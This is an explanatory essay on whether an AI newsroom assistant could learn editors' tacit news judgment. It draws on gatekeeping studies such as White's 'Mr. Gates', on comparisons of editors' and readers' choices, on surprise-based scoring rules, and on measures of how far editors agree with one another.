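# Learning Tacit Professional Judgment from Imitation and Feedback: The Case of Newsworthiness

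## What newsworthiness is and what it would mean to learn it

Newsworthiness is the judgment that an event or a document deserves a news report, or a more prominent report than some other event. Editors make this judgment all day, usually quickly and mostly without being able to say how. When journalists or scholars explain it, they appeal to news values, which are criteria such as impact, surprise or closeness. Scholars have published many overlapping lists of these values, and they also disagree about what kind of thing a news value is. *Delving into the Discourse* (Bednarek and Caple, 2017) cites some writers who locate news values in journalists' minds, some who treat them as newsroom routine, and some who call them ideology.

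New reporters learn to judge newsworthiness on the job. Newsrooms have started to use AI systems to sort what comes in, so it has become a practical question whether software can learn this too, from written rules, editors' past choices or editors' corrections.

### How items reach a newsroom

The cultural theorist Stuart Hall wrote in 1973 that only a tiny proportion of the day's events become visible as potential stories, and that the media turn only a small fraction of those into news. Harcup and O'Neill quote the passage near the start of *What Is News?* (2001), their own attempt to define news values.

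The first of these losses is easy to see in local government. The San Francisco Chronicle works in a region of nine counties and more than 100 municipalities, and admits that its reporters cannot cover the scores of public meetings held there. Bay City News's *Datebook Assistant Playbook* (2025) describes how one employee, Kathy Pfrommer, compiles a twice-daily calendar of meetings and events for journalists in the same region. She goes through dozens of agendas by hand, each in its own format. If nobody opens an agenda, nothing on it can become news, however important.

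Other items arrive unrequested, as press releases, news agency reports and other outlets' stories. There are far too many of these, so someone has to throw most of them out.

Several newsrooms now use software for part of this work. Connecticut Public, a public broadcaster, runs a tool that downloads the video of a town meeting, transcribes it and applies prompts that the newsroom wrote. The tool then posts up to three potentially newsworthy items to an internal channel, and journalists decide whether to pursue them (Local Media Association, *How Connecticut Public used AI to uncover more local stories*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer built a tool called Scrape to find neighborhood-level leads over a wider area (Lenfest Institute, *How The Philadelphia Inquirer built Scrape*, 2026). In Colorado, a company looking for someone to run a new daily in Aurora promised in an email that its AI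 would cover the city's meetings while "the editor provides local judgment" (quoted in Hutchins, *AI 'newsroom' coming to your town in Colorado?*, 2026). But the judgment is not left entirely to people, because software that reduces a long meeting to a few items has already rejected the rest.

### Gates and gatekeepers

Gatekeeping is the process by which a few items out of many get published. The term comes from research on food habits. In 1942 the social psychologist Kurt Lewin had his staff interview 107 housewives in a midwestern town to learn why people eat what they eat. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), Lewin observed that someone in the family eats most of the food that reaches the table, so he asked how food gets there. It travels through channels, such as the store or the garden, and at each step a person he called the gatekeeper decides whether it goes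 further. Anyone who hoped to change a family's diet had to find out who the gatekeeper was and how she thought.

Lewin also noticed that the same consideration can push in opposite directions on the two sides of a gate. A high price is a reason not to buy a cut of meat, but once the housewife has bought it, the price is a reason to make sure that nobody wastes it. In the version collected in *Field Theory in Social Science*, he added that this also holds for a news item moving through a group. (An editor who has kept a reporter at a trial for a week has a similar motive to print something about the trial.) He also wrote there that either impartial rules or gatekeepers govern a gate. A machine that sorts news could work either way, by applying rules that someone has written out or by standing in for a particular editor.

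### Mr. Gates

David Manning White, who had known Lewin at the University of Iowa, applied the idea to a newsroom. In *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964), he studied a wire editor he called Mr. Gates, who was in his mid-forties and had about 25 years in journalism. Mr. Gates chose the national and international news for a morning paper of about 30,000 circulation in an industrial midwestern city. Reese and Ballinger, who corresponded with White, report in *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (2001) that the editor taught journalism part-time for White, so he was not a random choice.

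Three agencies supplied the copy: the Associated Press, United Press and International News Service. For a week in February 1949, Mr. Gates put every dispatch he rejected into a box beside his desk. At one in the morning, after finishing his pages, he went back through the box and wrote on each dispatch why he had rejected it, if he could remember. This took him up to two hours a night. Roughly 12,000 column inches came in that week, and he used 1,297, about a tenth.

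White put 423 of the notes in a group where Mr. Gates had rejected the event as not worth reporting, and 910 in a group where he had chosen among reports of the same event. The second label fits badly, since most of those 910 notes are about space in the paper. The last column below therefore regroups the notes by what each seems to concern.

| Mr. Gates's notes | Times | White's group | What they concern |
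|---|---|---|---|
| "No space", "would use if space", "good, if space", too late | 640 | choosing among reports | circumstances |
| Waiting for a later story or more information | 172 | choosing among reports | circumstances |
| "Not interesting", "no interest here" | 104 | not worth reporting | worth |
| Dull, vague or dragging writing | 80 | not worth reporting | the version |
| "No good", "slop", "B.S." | 67 | not worth reporting | worth |
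| Too much on the subject already | 62 | not worth reporting | circumstances |
| Trivial, "would ignore", wasted space | 55 | not worth reporting | worth |
| "Too far away", "out of area" | 40 | choosing among reports | worth |
| "Too regional" | 36 | choosing among reports | worth |
| "Never use" | 23 | not worth reporting | worth |
| Preferred another agency's version | 20 | choosing among reports | the version |
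| "Propaganda", "he's too Red", "sour grapes" | 18 | not worth reporting | worth |
| "Wouldn't use", suicide stories, poor taste | 14 | not worth reporting | worth |
| "Bannered yesterday", "I missed this one" | 2 | choosing among reports | circumstances |

Some of these placements are arguable ("slop" may well be a remark about prose), but on this count only 357 of the 1,333 notes, a little over a quarter, concern what the story was worth to the paper's readers. About two thirds concern circumstances: how full the page was, what the paper had already run, and what might come in later. On 375 dispatches, Mr. Gates wrote that he would use the item, or that it was good, if he had space. He judged these stories favorably and still rejected them. White found that the later a dispatch came in, the more likely the note was to be about space. A story with a good chance of making the front page at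 7:30 might not get the last few inches at 11.

White concluded that news selection is "highly subjective" and rests on the editor's experiences, attitudes and expectations. The colorful notes and Mr. Gates's answers to four written questions support him. Mr. Gates admitted disliking "Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer", and said that he did not help the Catholic Church much and preferred stories that fitted the paper's editorial policies. But very few notes were openly ideological, as Reese and Ballinger point out, and later writers have quoted them far more often than their number deserves. The tallies alone are weak evidence for White's conclusion, and also weak evidence against it, because a neutral note can conceal a dislike. That week all three agencies carried a statement by Cardinal Stritch criticizing press coverage of the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty. Mr. Gates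 wrote "Would pass, propaganda itself" on the first version, "No space—pure propaganda" on the second, and only "Would pass" on the third. If he had seen only the third version, his note would not have shown that the statement annoyed him.

Other gatekeepers had made most of the selection before the news reached Mr. Gates. Reese and Ballinger cite later work showing that he largely reproduced the mix of subjects the agencies sent him, and a study by Walter Gieber in which sixteen wire editors made similar choices. In October 1966 Paul Snider repeated the original study with Mr. Gates, now 63 and at the same desk, and had him annotate the items he rejected over five days. *På återbesök hos Mr. Gates* (Spetz, 1967) summarizes the results for a Swedish government board. The paper now took one agency instead of three, and Mr. Gates used 32 percent of what it sent, against about 11 percent in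 1949. The daily supply had fallen by more than three quarters, while the daily amount he printed had fallen by only about a third. "No space" was still his most frequent reason for rejecting an item. The comparison is rough because much else had changed at the paper, but it would be odd to read the higher percentage as a change in his standards, since an item's chance of publication depends heavily on what else arrives that day.

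### Tacit, contested and noisy

People who say that news judgment is "subjective" can mean at least three things, and the cure for one does nothing for the others.

A judgment is tacit when people make it reliably but cannot fully explain how. For example, English speakers say "a big red ball" and think "a red big ball" sounds wrong. They agree almost perfectly, and each uses the same order every time, but few could state the rule.

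A concept is contested when competent users disagree, with reasons, about how to apply it and have no agreed way to settle the dispute. For example, two roommates might disagree about what fairness requires when they split the rent. One thinks each should pay half, and the other thinks each should pay in proportion to income. Each can state their rule in a sentence and will get the same figure from it every month, so the disagreement doesn't come from rules that are hard to state or inconsistently applied.

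A judgment is noisy when it varies for no reason that the judge would defend. If a clerk counts the lines in a foot-high stack of wire copy twice, the totals will probably differ. Everyone knows what a line is without having a theory of lines, so the difference comes from mistakes in counting.

Newsworthiness appears to have all three properties at once. For the tacit part there is decent evidence. A Danish editor told Schultz (2007), in *The Journalistic Gut Feeling*, that believing in a story "has to do with a feeling", and that he or she asks whether the headline is already visible. Schultz watched editorial conferences at a Danish television newsroom and found five news values that journalists stated openly. She also identified a sixth, exclusivity, which shaped their choices while staying unspoken. Mr. Gates's notes point the same way, since "no good" and "slop" only repeat the verdict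 in stronger words. He also said that he went for human interest stories "in a big way", but he used about 7 percent of the human interest copy he received, less than his average for all copy. (The Mindszenty trial, which White filed under human interest, probably filled that pile with near-duplicates, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks.)

White recognized something similar in his own work. On a Peoria copy desk in 1947, he trimmed the columns of Westbrook Pegler, a conservative he disliked, until the managing editor remarked that they were getting shorter. White answered that he was sparing the feelings of Catholic readers, but he later conceded to Reese and Ballinger that his politics had undoubtedly affected his editing. An editor can therefore explain a news judgment sincerely and still be wrong about the reason for it.

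The three properties call for different treatment. Averaging many judgments reduces noise, but it doesn't resolve disagreements. If two editors disagree on principle, averaging their judgments may produce a front page that neither would defend. When a judgment is tacit, the natural approach is to collect examples of it, because editors asked for the rule will give an incomplete one.

### Ten agenda items and three stories

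An invented example makes this more concrete. A small local newsroom has an assistant, an AI system that reads the city council's agenda and ranks the items by newsworthiness. The newsroom has room for three stories. Tonight's agenda has ten items:

1. Renewal of the road-salt contract with the same supplier
2. Rezoning of a closed school for 180 apartments
3. A proclamation honoring the high school swim team
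4. A $310,000 settlement of a lawsuit against the police, listed for approval without discussion
5. A 9 percent rise in water rates
6. Two appointments to the library board
7. A four-way stop at a junction where a cyclist died last spring
8. A new supplier for the city's email
9. A liquor license for a restaurant owned by a council member's brother
10. A first vote on restricting leaf blowers

One editor picks the police settlement, the apartments and the water rates. A colleague replaces the water rates, which everyone expected, with the liquor license, arguing that a local paper exists to watch for favors of that kind. Their disagreement is a contest over what a local paper is for. If the first editor picked the four-way stop from the same list on another evening and couldn't say what had changed, that would be noise. Both editors put the police settlement first within seconds, and when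 asked why, one says that it "smells". This quick judgment is probably the tacit part.

The newsroom could teach its assistant in three ways.

Specification means stating explicitly what the system should do, as rules, weights, a prompt or a charter. The editors might write, "Rank high anything that raises household bills, and anything costly that the council plans to approve without discussion." Connecticut Public's prompts are a specification. Everyone can read and dispute such a text, but it contains only what its writers managed to put into words.

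In imitation learning, developers train a model to reproduce decisions that people have made, without anyone having to state a rule. Here they would collect several years of agendas, mark which items became stories, and train the assistant to predict the marks. But the model would also learn from whatever else shaped the record, including lack of space. If it were trained naively on Mr. Gates's week, it would treat the 375 dispatches he liked but had no room for as stories he thought were not newsworthy.

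When the assistant learns from feedback rather than imitation, it produces a ranking first. People then rate the ranking, compare it with another, or correct it, for instance by moving the liquor license from eighth place to second. Developers train the model on these responses. This method suits judgments that people find easier to apply to a finished list than to explain. What the assistant learns also depends on who gives the feedback and how carefully they review the ranking.

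Anyone who works on aligning AI systems, which means getting them to act as people intend, faces the same choice. Some of what people want from these systems is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. Much of it takes judgment more like that of the two editors. An assistant has to judge when an answer needs a caveat, or whether a request is harmful enough to refuse. An AI agent that has worked unattended overnight has to decide which few of its thousands of actions to report to a person, which is very nearly a news judgment. Developers teach such judgment with written principles, examples and ratings, and the people who write the principles and give the ratings also disagree with one another, make mistakes, and know more than they can explain. News is convenient to study because editors leave a dated public record of what they chose, and researchers have been asking them since 1949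 about what that record leaves out.

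## Choosing which judgment to learn

Before the newsroom can teach its council assistant anything, it has to decide what a correct ranking would be. "The most newsworthy items first" sounds like an answer, but it could mean at least five things:

- what the paper published
- what its editors say is newsworthy when someone asks them
- what the editors think, on reflection, the paper ought to publish
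- what readers choose to read
- what would leave readers best informed

The ten agenda items come out in a different order under each. The top threes below are invented, like the agenda itself.

| Target | Top three | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the paper published | Water rates, apartments, swim team | The water utility sent a chart and the coach sent a photograph. The reporter who could have looked into the police settlement was on vacation. |
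| What editors say when asked | Police settlement, apartments, water rates | This is the first editor's quick ranking. |
| What editors think ought to run | Police settlement, liquor license, apartments | After an argument, the first editor accepts that everyone expected the water rates and that nobody else will check the license. |
| What readers choose | Leaf blowers, four-way stop, swim team | Most people have a neighbor with a leaf blower, and the swimmers have parents. |
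| What would best inform readers | Four-way stop, apartments, police settlement | Drivers need to know about the junction, neighbors can still object to the apartments, and few people had heard of the lawsuit. |

No item makes all five lists. If the assistant learned to predict readers' choices perfectly, it would put leaf blowers first, and both editors would report that as an error.

### What the paper published

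The published record is the easiest target to collect. Researchers have often used it, assuming that a long front-page story is more newsworthy than a short one inside. Pamela Shoemaker, a communication scholar, assumed this too until she and Akiba Cohen studied the news in ten countries with very different political systems, including Chile, Jordan, China and the United States. They published the study as *News Around the World*.

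Shoemaker (2006), in *News and newsworthiness*, describes the part of the study that tested the assumption. In each country, the researchers assembled four types of focus group: journalists, public relations practitioners, and audience members of high and of low socioeconomic status. Participants ranked sets of ten headlines by newsworthiness. The headlines came from their local newspaper of several months earlier, and each set ranged from the most prominent story to the least. Prominence was a story's length, weighted by its placement in the paper.

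In all ten countries, journalists, public relations people and both kinds of audience ranked the stories similarly. In most countries, their rankings also correlated positively with how prominently their newspaper had displayed the stories, but much less strongly than the groups' rankings correlated with one another. In some countries this correlation was negative, meaning that people tended to rank higher the stories their paper had played down. Shoemaker concluded that researchers should stop using prominence to measure newsworthiness.

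Shoemaker gives no coefficients for these relationships, so it is hard to tell how weak "weaker" is. Every headline also came from a story that the paper had printed, so the exercise tested how editors placed stories, not how they rejected them. Participants ranked the stories months later, by which time a story that had deserved the front page may have come to nothing. Hindsight would have affected all four groups in the same way, so their agreement with one another doesn't rule out its influence. Jonathan Stray, discussing the finding in *What is news when the audience is editor* (2009), adds that participants may have misreported their judgments, for instance under social pressure. Even with these doubts, a negative relationship in several countries is hard to reconcile with the idea that prominence mainly reflects what editors think newsworthy.

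Editors' decisions also reflect limits on staff, space and readers' attention, according to Gina Chua, who ran the Asian Wall Street Journal from Hong Kong in the 1990s and early 2000s. The paper had about 80 journalists and an average of 24 pages, and its readers were busy businesspeople. Promising ideas went unreported because nobody was free to follow them up, and editors cut stories to fit the page. All of this, Chua (2026) writes in *Judgment Call*, went into "a black box called 'news judgment'". Some of that judgment was fundamental, such as novelty, importance and a duty to the public, and the rest was a sensible response to the paper's limits.

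Those limits are now changing, because a website has no fixed length and software can write up a meeting that no reporter attends. Chua's example is AlaskaNews.com, where an AI agent called Walter goes through filings, documents and videos, turns them into stories and publishes most of them without human review. Chua asks what newsrooms should cover if they can cover 50 times as much as they do now.

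A model trained on old decisions will also copy the limits behind them, including some that are harder to spot than Mr. Gates's lack of space. Suppose the local paper has never had time to look up who owns the restaurants that apply for liquor licenses. Its archive will contain hundreds of licenses and no stories about them, so a model trained on it will rank licenses near the bottom. If the newsroom then gets a tool that checks ownership in seconds, the reason for ignoring licenses will be gone, but the model will still rank them near the bottom.

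An archive also preserves failures that extra pages would not have fixed. Chua mentions, for example, how poorly The New York Times served LGBT people in the city in the 1970s and 1980s.

Chua is less convincing on attention. Nat Herz, who interviewed Walter for the Anchorage Press, objected that the site already carries more than any "rational, healthy reader will want to sort through". Chua expects this to become a problem of distribution, as readers' own AI agents find the stories that suit them. But those agents would still have to choose a few stories from many, which is a large part of the editor's problem. It is also difficult to separate an experienced editor's judgment from the limits the editor worked under. Someone who has spent twenty years filling 24 pages has learned what deserves a column in a paper of that size, and may have no separate opinion about what would deserve one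 if space were unlimited.

### What editors say and what they would defend

Asking editors directly removes some of these accidents, since an editor's ranking of a list doesn't depend on who is on vacation. But editors can be asked either how they judge news or how they should. In *Determinants of News Content*, Strömbäck, Karlsson and Hopmann (2012) asked Swedish journalists how important various properties of an event are when journalists decide what is news, and how important those properties should be. The two sets of answers differed significantly, meaning that Swedish journalists think their trade gives some properties too much or too little weight.

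Both sets of answers are journalists' perceptions, so the survey is not direct evidence of what drove selection in their newsrooms. But it shows that "learn what editors think" is an incomplete instruction, because an assistant that learned how editors believe selection works would reproduce habits that the same editors criticize.

A survey answer about what should matter also falls short of a reflective judgment. To get closer to one, the newsroom could have the first editor rank the agenda, listen to the colleague's case for the liquor license, and rank it again the next morning. The later ranking seems the better target if the editor still stands by it, because it is the one the editor would defend to a reader who complained. However, this takes far more time per item. Reflection may also make tacit judgment worse, because an editor who has to give reasons may favor items with reasons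 that are easy to state, such as a large dollar figure, over an item that merely felt wrong.

### What readers choose

Pablo Boczkowski, a communication scholar at Northwestern University, and several colleagues compared what journalists promote with what readers open. He describes the early studies in a column for Communications of the ACM, *The Divergent Online News Preferences of Journalists and Readers*. On each day of data collection, research assistants took the first ten stories on a site's homepage as the journalists' choices and the ten most viewed stories as the readers'. They then calculated what share of each list concerned public affairs, meaning politics, economics, business and international news.

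Journalists chose more public affairs stories than readers did on every site. On four American sites, the gap was 13 percentage points at Yahoo News and the Seattle Post-Intelligencer, 14 at CNN and 17 at the Chicago Tribune. On eleven newspaper sites in Western Europe and Latin America, it averaged 19 points and ranged from 9 at Clarín in Argentina to 30 at The Guardian. The gap varied little with a site's political leaning, averaging 21 points on conservative sites and 19 on centrist and liberal ones.

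The two lists influence each other, because journalists promote stories they expect people to like, and people click on what they see at the top of the page. To get around this, the researchers repeated the American analysis without the stories that appeared on both lists, and the gaps grew by an average of 19 points. Most or all of that growth is probably arithmetic rather than evidence that the underlying preferences are further apart, so the original gaps are safer to use. Suppose six of the journalists' ten stories and four of the readers' ten are about public affairs, a gap of 20 points. If the lists share five stories, removing them takes the same public-affairs stories from each side. The lists still differ by two such stories, but now out of five, so the gap becomes 40 points without any new information about what anybody prefers.

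*The news gap* (Boczkowski and Mitchelstein, 2013) extended the work to more than 50,000 stories on twenty sites in seven countries. It found that the gap is wide in normal times and narrows during elections and government crises. According to a *Book Review* published by LSE (2014), most of the change comes from readers, whose choices vary more than journalists' do. If the newsroom aims at readers' choices, its target will therefore change with political events.

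These results need not contradict Shoemaker and Cohen's finding that audiences and journalists agree. Shoemaker and Cohen asked people which stories were newsworthy, while Boczkowski and his colleagues recorded which stories people opened. In an article for Northwestern (2013), Boczkowski mentions a day when the most viewed story on the site of Der Tagesspiegel, a Berlin newspaper, was about the resignation of a soccer club's manager. People may have clicked on it without thinking it was the most important news in Germany.

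Reading choices are still related to judgments of newsworthiness. *Testing the Effects of Relative Newsworthiness on News Selection* (Kim and Lu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 982 White American participants saw four headlines at a time, in a layout like that of the Apple News app, and picked the story they would most like to read. Participants also rated the newsworthiness of other headlines from the same pool, and the researchers used these ratings to score each headline. People were more likely to pick a headline that was rated above the others on the screen, but this effect was much weaker when the headline came from a news source on the other side of politics. Readers' choices therefore contain some information about newsworthiness, but they also reflect curiosity, loyalty and the other contents of the page. Even where clicks are a useful training signal, they are a poor substitute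 for the judgment.

### What would best inform readers

*What is Newsworthy?* (Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of newsworthiness that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. In its economic model, a reader has to act but doesn't know how some matter has turned out. A news outlet knows the outcome and can report it, at a cost that includes the value of whatever else it could have covered. If the outlet reports, the reader acts on the facts, and if not, on prior expectations. The benefit of a report is the regret it spares the reader, meaning how much worse the uninformed action would have turned out than the informed one. An outlet that wants only to serve its reader will report whenever this regret is at least as large as the cost.

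In their main result, Armona and colleagues proved that the reader's regret is always a proper scoring rule, applied to the reader's expectations as if they were a forecast. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by stating what they really believe. The probability that a well-meaning outlet reports an outcome therefore rises with this penalty, which measures how badly the reader's expectations predicted the outcome.

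The simplest proper rule for a yes-or-no event is the quadratic one:

penalty = (outcome − stated probability)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the rule is proper.

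Suppose residents think there is a 90 percent chance that the council will raise water rates. They put the chance that it will reject the four-way stop at 5 percent, because a cyclist has died at that intersection.

| Event | Residents' probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council raises water rates | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Council rejects the four-way stop | 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 |

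If the council does both, the rejected stop scores about ninety times as high as the rate rise. Suppose an event must score above 0.3 to deserve a place in the paper that night. The paper should then report the stop and leave out the rate rise. On a night with so much other news that the threshold is 0.95, it should report neither, but the scores stay the same. An advantage of this definition is that it separates an event's worth from the competition for space, whereas an archive mixes the two.

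When an outcome is a number, such as the unemployment rate, Armona and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the quadratic rule to every question of the form "Is the result at most *x*?" and adds up the penalties. Using ABC, CBS and NBC evening news broadcasts from between 1968 and 2013, they compared the score with coverage of four subjects: the stock market, unemployment, rain and snow, and American military deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. The networks were more likely to cover each subject on days when its score was higher.

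The score also explained some apparent bias, including a preference for bad news. The networks were 5.4 percentage points more likely to report the unemployment rate when it had risen, but large rises are more common than large falls, so the bad news also tended to be more surprising. Controlling for the score reduced the difference to 2.4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The networks were also 10 points more likely to report deaths in Iraq than deaths in Afghanistan. With the same control, this difference fell to −1.1 points, because the numbers in Iraq were harder to predict.

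However, the score is an incomplete definition of what a paper should print. The economists themselves say that their model counts only the practical value of information and the cost of conveying it. In the liquor license example, if residents are already 95 percent sure that the council does favors for its members' relatives, the news that it has done another one scores 0.0025. By this measure, the more often residents expect corruption, the less newsworthy each confirmed case becomes. The second editor would still run the story, because publicity may embarrass the council into stopping, and because residents may protest only when they know that their neighbors know too. The model omits both benefits because it covers only one reader making one private decision.

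The quadratic score also ignores the stakes. An unexpected choice of email supplier, to which residents had given a 5 percent probability, would score 0.90, the same as the rejected stop. The general theory allows for stakes because it derives the scoring rule from what readers lose by acting on wrong expectations. But someone then has to judge how much a resident loses by not knowing about a police settlement, compared with not knowing about a junction, which is close to what the two editors were arguing about. Armona and colleagues chose a default score that takes no account of who is affected or whether the news is good or bad. This makes it useful for detecting bias, but it also means the score can't be used to decide what a newsroom should care about.

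The formula is also hard to apply. Residents had some expectation about water rates, but most had never heard of the lawsuit against the police, so it isn't obvious what probability to assign to the lawsuit.

### The norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should align an AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role, not with the preferences of its users, its developers or humanity as a whole.

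Their argument starts from the instability of preferences, which change, vary with the context and respond to what others want. When preferences conflict, a developer needs some further standard to decide which of them the system should follow, so they can't be the whole target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that much of what developers call preference data actually records "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. An annotator who compares two chatbot answers is usually judging how well each one follows the instructions or avoids harm, which can differ both from what the annotator would enjoy and from what the annotator thinks best overall. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, but developers can't learn from this whether the model ought to generate them. On this view, preferences are evidence about a standard. *AI Value Alignment for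 Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts this reading and adds that the evidence stays fixed once developers collect it, while people and the world go on changing.

The proposal suits editors well because they already distinguish between what they like and what belongs in the paper. Mr. Gates disliked Truman's economics, but that dislike was not part of a wire editor's job. A developer who wanted to capture the role would treat it as an error in the data, although copying Mr. Gates's preferences would require preserving it.

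The proposal also affects how the newsroom should collect its rankings. "Which of these stories would you rather read?" asks for a personal preference, while "Which three should our readers get from tonight's meeting?" asks for a professional judgment. An assistant that suggests stories to editors should probably learn from considered answers to the second question, because the editors will have to defend the result. The archive, clicks and surprise scores can still serve as evidence of what those answers would be.

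But wording the question carefully will not be enough. In an experiment summarized on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Pashler and Heriot asked 569 people to rate how important various stories were to the readers of a general-circulation newspaper, disregarding how interesting they personally found the events. These instructions asked for something very like an editor's judgment, yet on all six political issues, people gave higher ratings to stories that supported their own side's arguments. The participants were ordinary American adults, and journalists may do better with training and practice.

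A deeper objection is that people disagree about the norms of the role itself. The first editor thinks a local paper should tell households what will affect them, while the colleague thinks it should watch for favors. Neither is expressing a personal taste. Even the criteria that working journalists take for granted are disputed. Constructive Institute's *Ten days when the news overlooked ordinary Danes* (2024) argues for new selection criteria that would give ordinary people a larger place in the news. Pew Research Center's *Journalists see political sorting of news audiences as a much bigger problem* found that American journalists were more likely than the public to say that not every side always deserves equal coverage. If the newsroom only tells its assistant to rank stories as a good editor would, the assistant will use whichever idea of a good editor its training happened to favor.

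Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that such standards are "oft-contested" and propose that the people affected should negotiate them. If those people do not reach agreement in practice, developers can work out what they would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each party can have its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree on principles more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

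They are probably right about principles, but that helps a newsroom less than it seems to. Both editors would quickly agree to "inform residents and hold the council to account," but they would still disagree about the third story, because the principle doesn't specify how to weigh accountability against news about a water bill. Separate systems are more promising. In a town with two papers, one can train its assistant to look for household costs and the other to look for favors, so a resident who reads both papers gets both kinds of story. But in a town with only one paper, stories that residents would want to know about may go unreported if its assistant ranks them too low.

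## Measuring how far editors agree

Suppose the newsroom wants the assistant to pick the three stories that its editors, after some thought, believe readers should get from tonight's meeting, and trains it on their answers. On the ten-item agenda, the assistant matches two of the first editor's three picks. Whether that is a good result depends on how closely editors agree with each other. The colleague who replaced the water rates with the liquor license also matched two, so on this agenda the assistant is as close to the first editor as another professional is. If editors in this newsroom normally agreed on all three, the same score would be poor.

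The newsroom therefore needs to know how far its editors agree before it trains anything. It could have several editors go through the same few dozen agendas separately. Once the assistant is in use, some of the editors' agreement may come from following its rankings. Measuring early can also save money. If the editors hardly agree, the question may be too vague, or they may want different things from the paper, and collecting ten thousand more answers won't fix either problem.

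### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two people make the same decision. Suppose two editors go through 100 items separately. Each accepts 20, and 10 of these are on both lists. They agree on 80% of the items, because they both accept 10 and both reject 70.

| | Second editor accepts | Second editor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First editor accepts | 10 | 10 |
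| First editor rejects | 10 | 70 |

The two editors agree on 80 percent of the items, but mostly on items that both rejected, and chance alone would produce many shared rejections. If each editor picked 20 of the 100 items at random, both would accept an item 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would reject it 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68 percent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two judges achieved:

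kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these editors, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when editors reject nearly everything. If two editors each accept one item out of 100 and choose different ones, they agree on 98 percent of the items, but their kappa is slightly below zero.

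### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement among editors also limits how well any model can match their ratings. To see why, assume that an editor's rating of a story is the sum of a judgment that all editors share and a personal part, which is unrelated to the shared judgment and to other editors' personal parts. Suppose that across many stories the shared judgment has a variance of 1 and the personal part a variance of 3.

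An editor's reliability is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part, which here is 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. Two such editors' ratings would also have a correlation of 0.25. If the newsroom averages three editors' ratings, the shared part stays as it is, but the personal parts partly cancel out and their variance falls from 3 to 1. The average therefore has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. For *k* editors who each have reliability *r*, the formula is:

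reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A perfect model of the shared judgment would have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1 with the three-editor average, which has a variance of 2. Their correlation would be 1 / √(1 × 2), or about 0.71, which is the square root of the average's reliability. This correlation is the agreement ceiling, and it is below 1 because the model can't predict what is left of the three editors' personal parts in the average.

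| Editors per story, each with reliability 0.25 | Reliability of their average | Agreement ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

A newsroom that hoped for a correlation near 1 might reject an assistant that scored 0.65, even though that score was close to the maximum. To raise the maximum, the newsroom needs more editors to rate each story. Asking the same three editors to rate more stories makes the estimate more precise but does not raise the maximum.

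### What papers chose from the same wire

Researchers in the 1950s were more worried that editors agreed too much. Breed (1955), a sociologist and former newspaperman, observed that many American papers led their front pages with the same stories. But when Guido Stempel compared the wire stories in six small Michigan dailies in 1959, he found overall agreement of only 31 percent. Only eight of the 764 stories ran in all six papers, according to Whitney and Becker in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*.

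The first of these figures exaggerates how much the papers differed, because six papers rarely all make the same choice. If each had tossed a coin for every story, all six would have used about 12 of the 764. The 31 percent is more informative. It presumably leaves out stories that no paper used, since counting joint rejections as agreement would push it much higher. With joint rejections left out, the two editors in the worked example agree on 10 of the 30 stories that either accepted, or 33 percent.

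Papers also agree less when they have different amounts of space. In 1964 Stempel studied 21 metropolitan papers, which used an average of 22 percent of the stories on the Associated Press's main wire. A New York paper used 11 percent, and the Rochester Times-Union used 34 percent. Even if those two papers had ranked the stories identically and the New York paper had just stopped sooner, only about a third of the stories used by either paper would have appeared in both.

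Gieber (1956), in *Across the Desk*, had a better view of how editors chose, because he interviewed them and watched them work. His sixteen wire editors worked at afternoon papers in Wisconsin that took only the AP wire. Together they used 51 percent of the items in his sample, though the share ranged from 36.7 percent at one paper to 69.4 percent at another. They consistently used the stories in the AP's "budget", its daily list of the main news. During a national steel strike, most of them ran a story about it only if it was on the budget. They differed over the rest of the items, and some that one editor considered trivial were news to another.

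Newspapers also agree much more about the mix of topics than about individual stories. Gold and Simmons studied 24 Iowa dailies that relied on one AP wire, and ranked 13 kinds of news by how much the wire supplied and how much each paper used. Whitney and Becker report a concordance of 0.915 between the rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical. But two papers can each devote a tenth of their wire space to crime without running any of the same crime stories. When Whitney and Becker had 46 Ohio editors choose 21 stories from each of two sets of 98, only seven stories in one set and 24 in the other were each chosen by at least half the editors. These editors all had the same list and the same amount of space, so lack of room can't explain why they differed.

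Paul Snider's 1966 follow-up study of Mr. Gates seems to allow a different comparison, between one editor and himself 17 years earlier. Mr. Gates's mix of topics followed the agencies' in both years, with rank correlations of 0.64 in 1949 and 0.80 in 1966. But the shares of space he gave the 13 categories in Spetz's summary had a rank correlation of only about 0.05 between the two years. Crime rose from last place to second, and farm news, which had been fifth in 1949, got no space in 1966.

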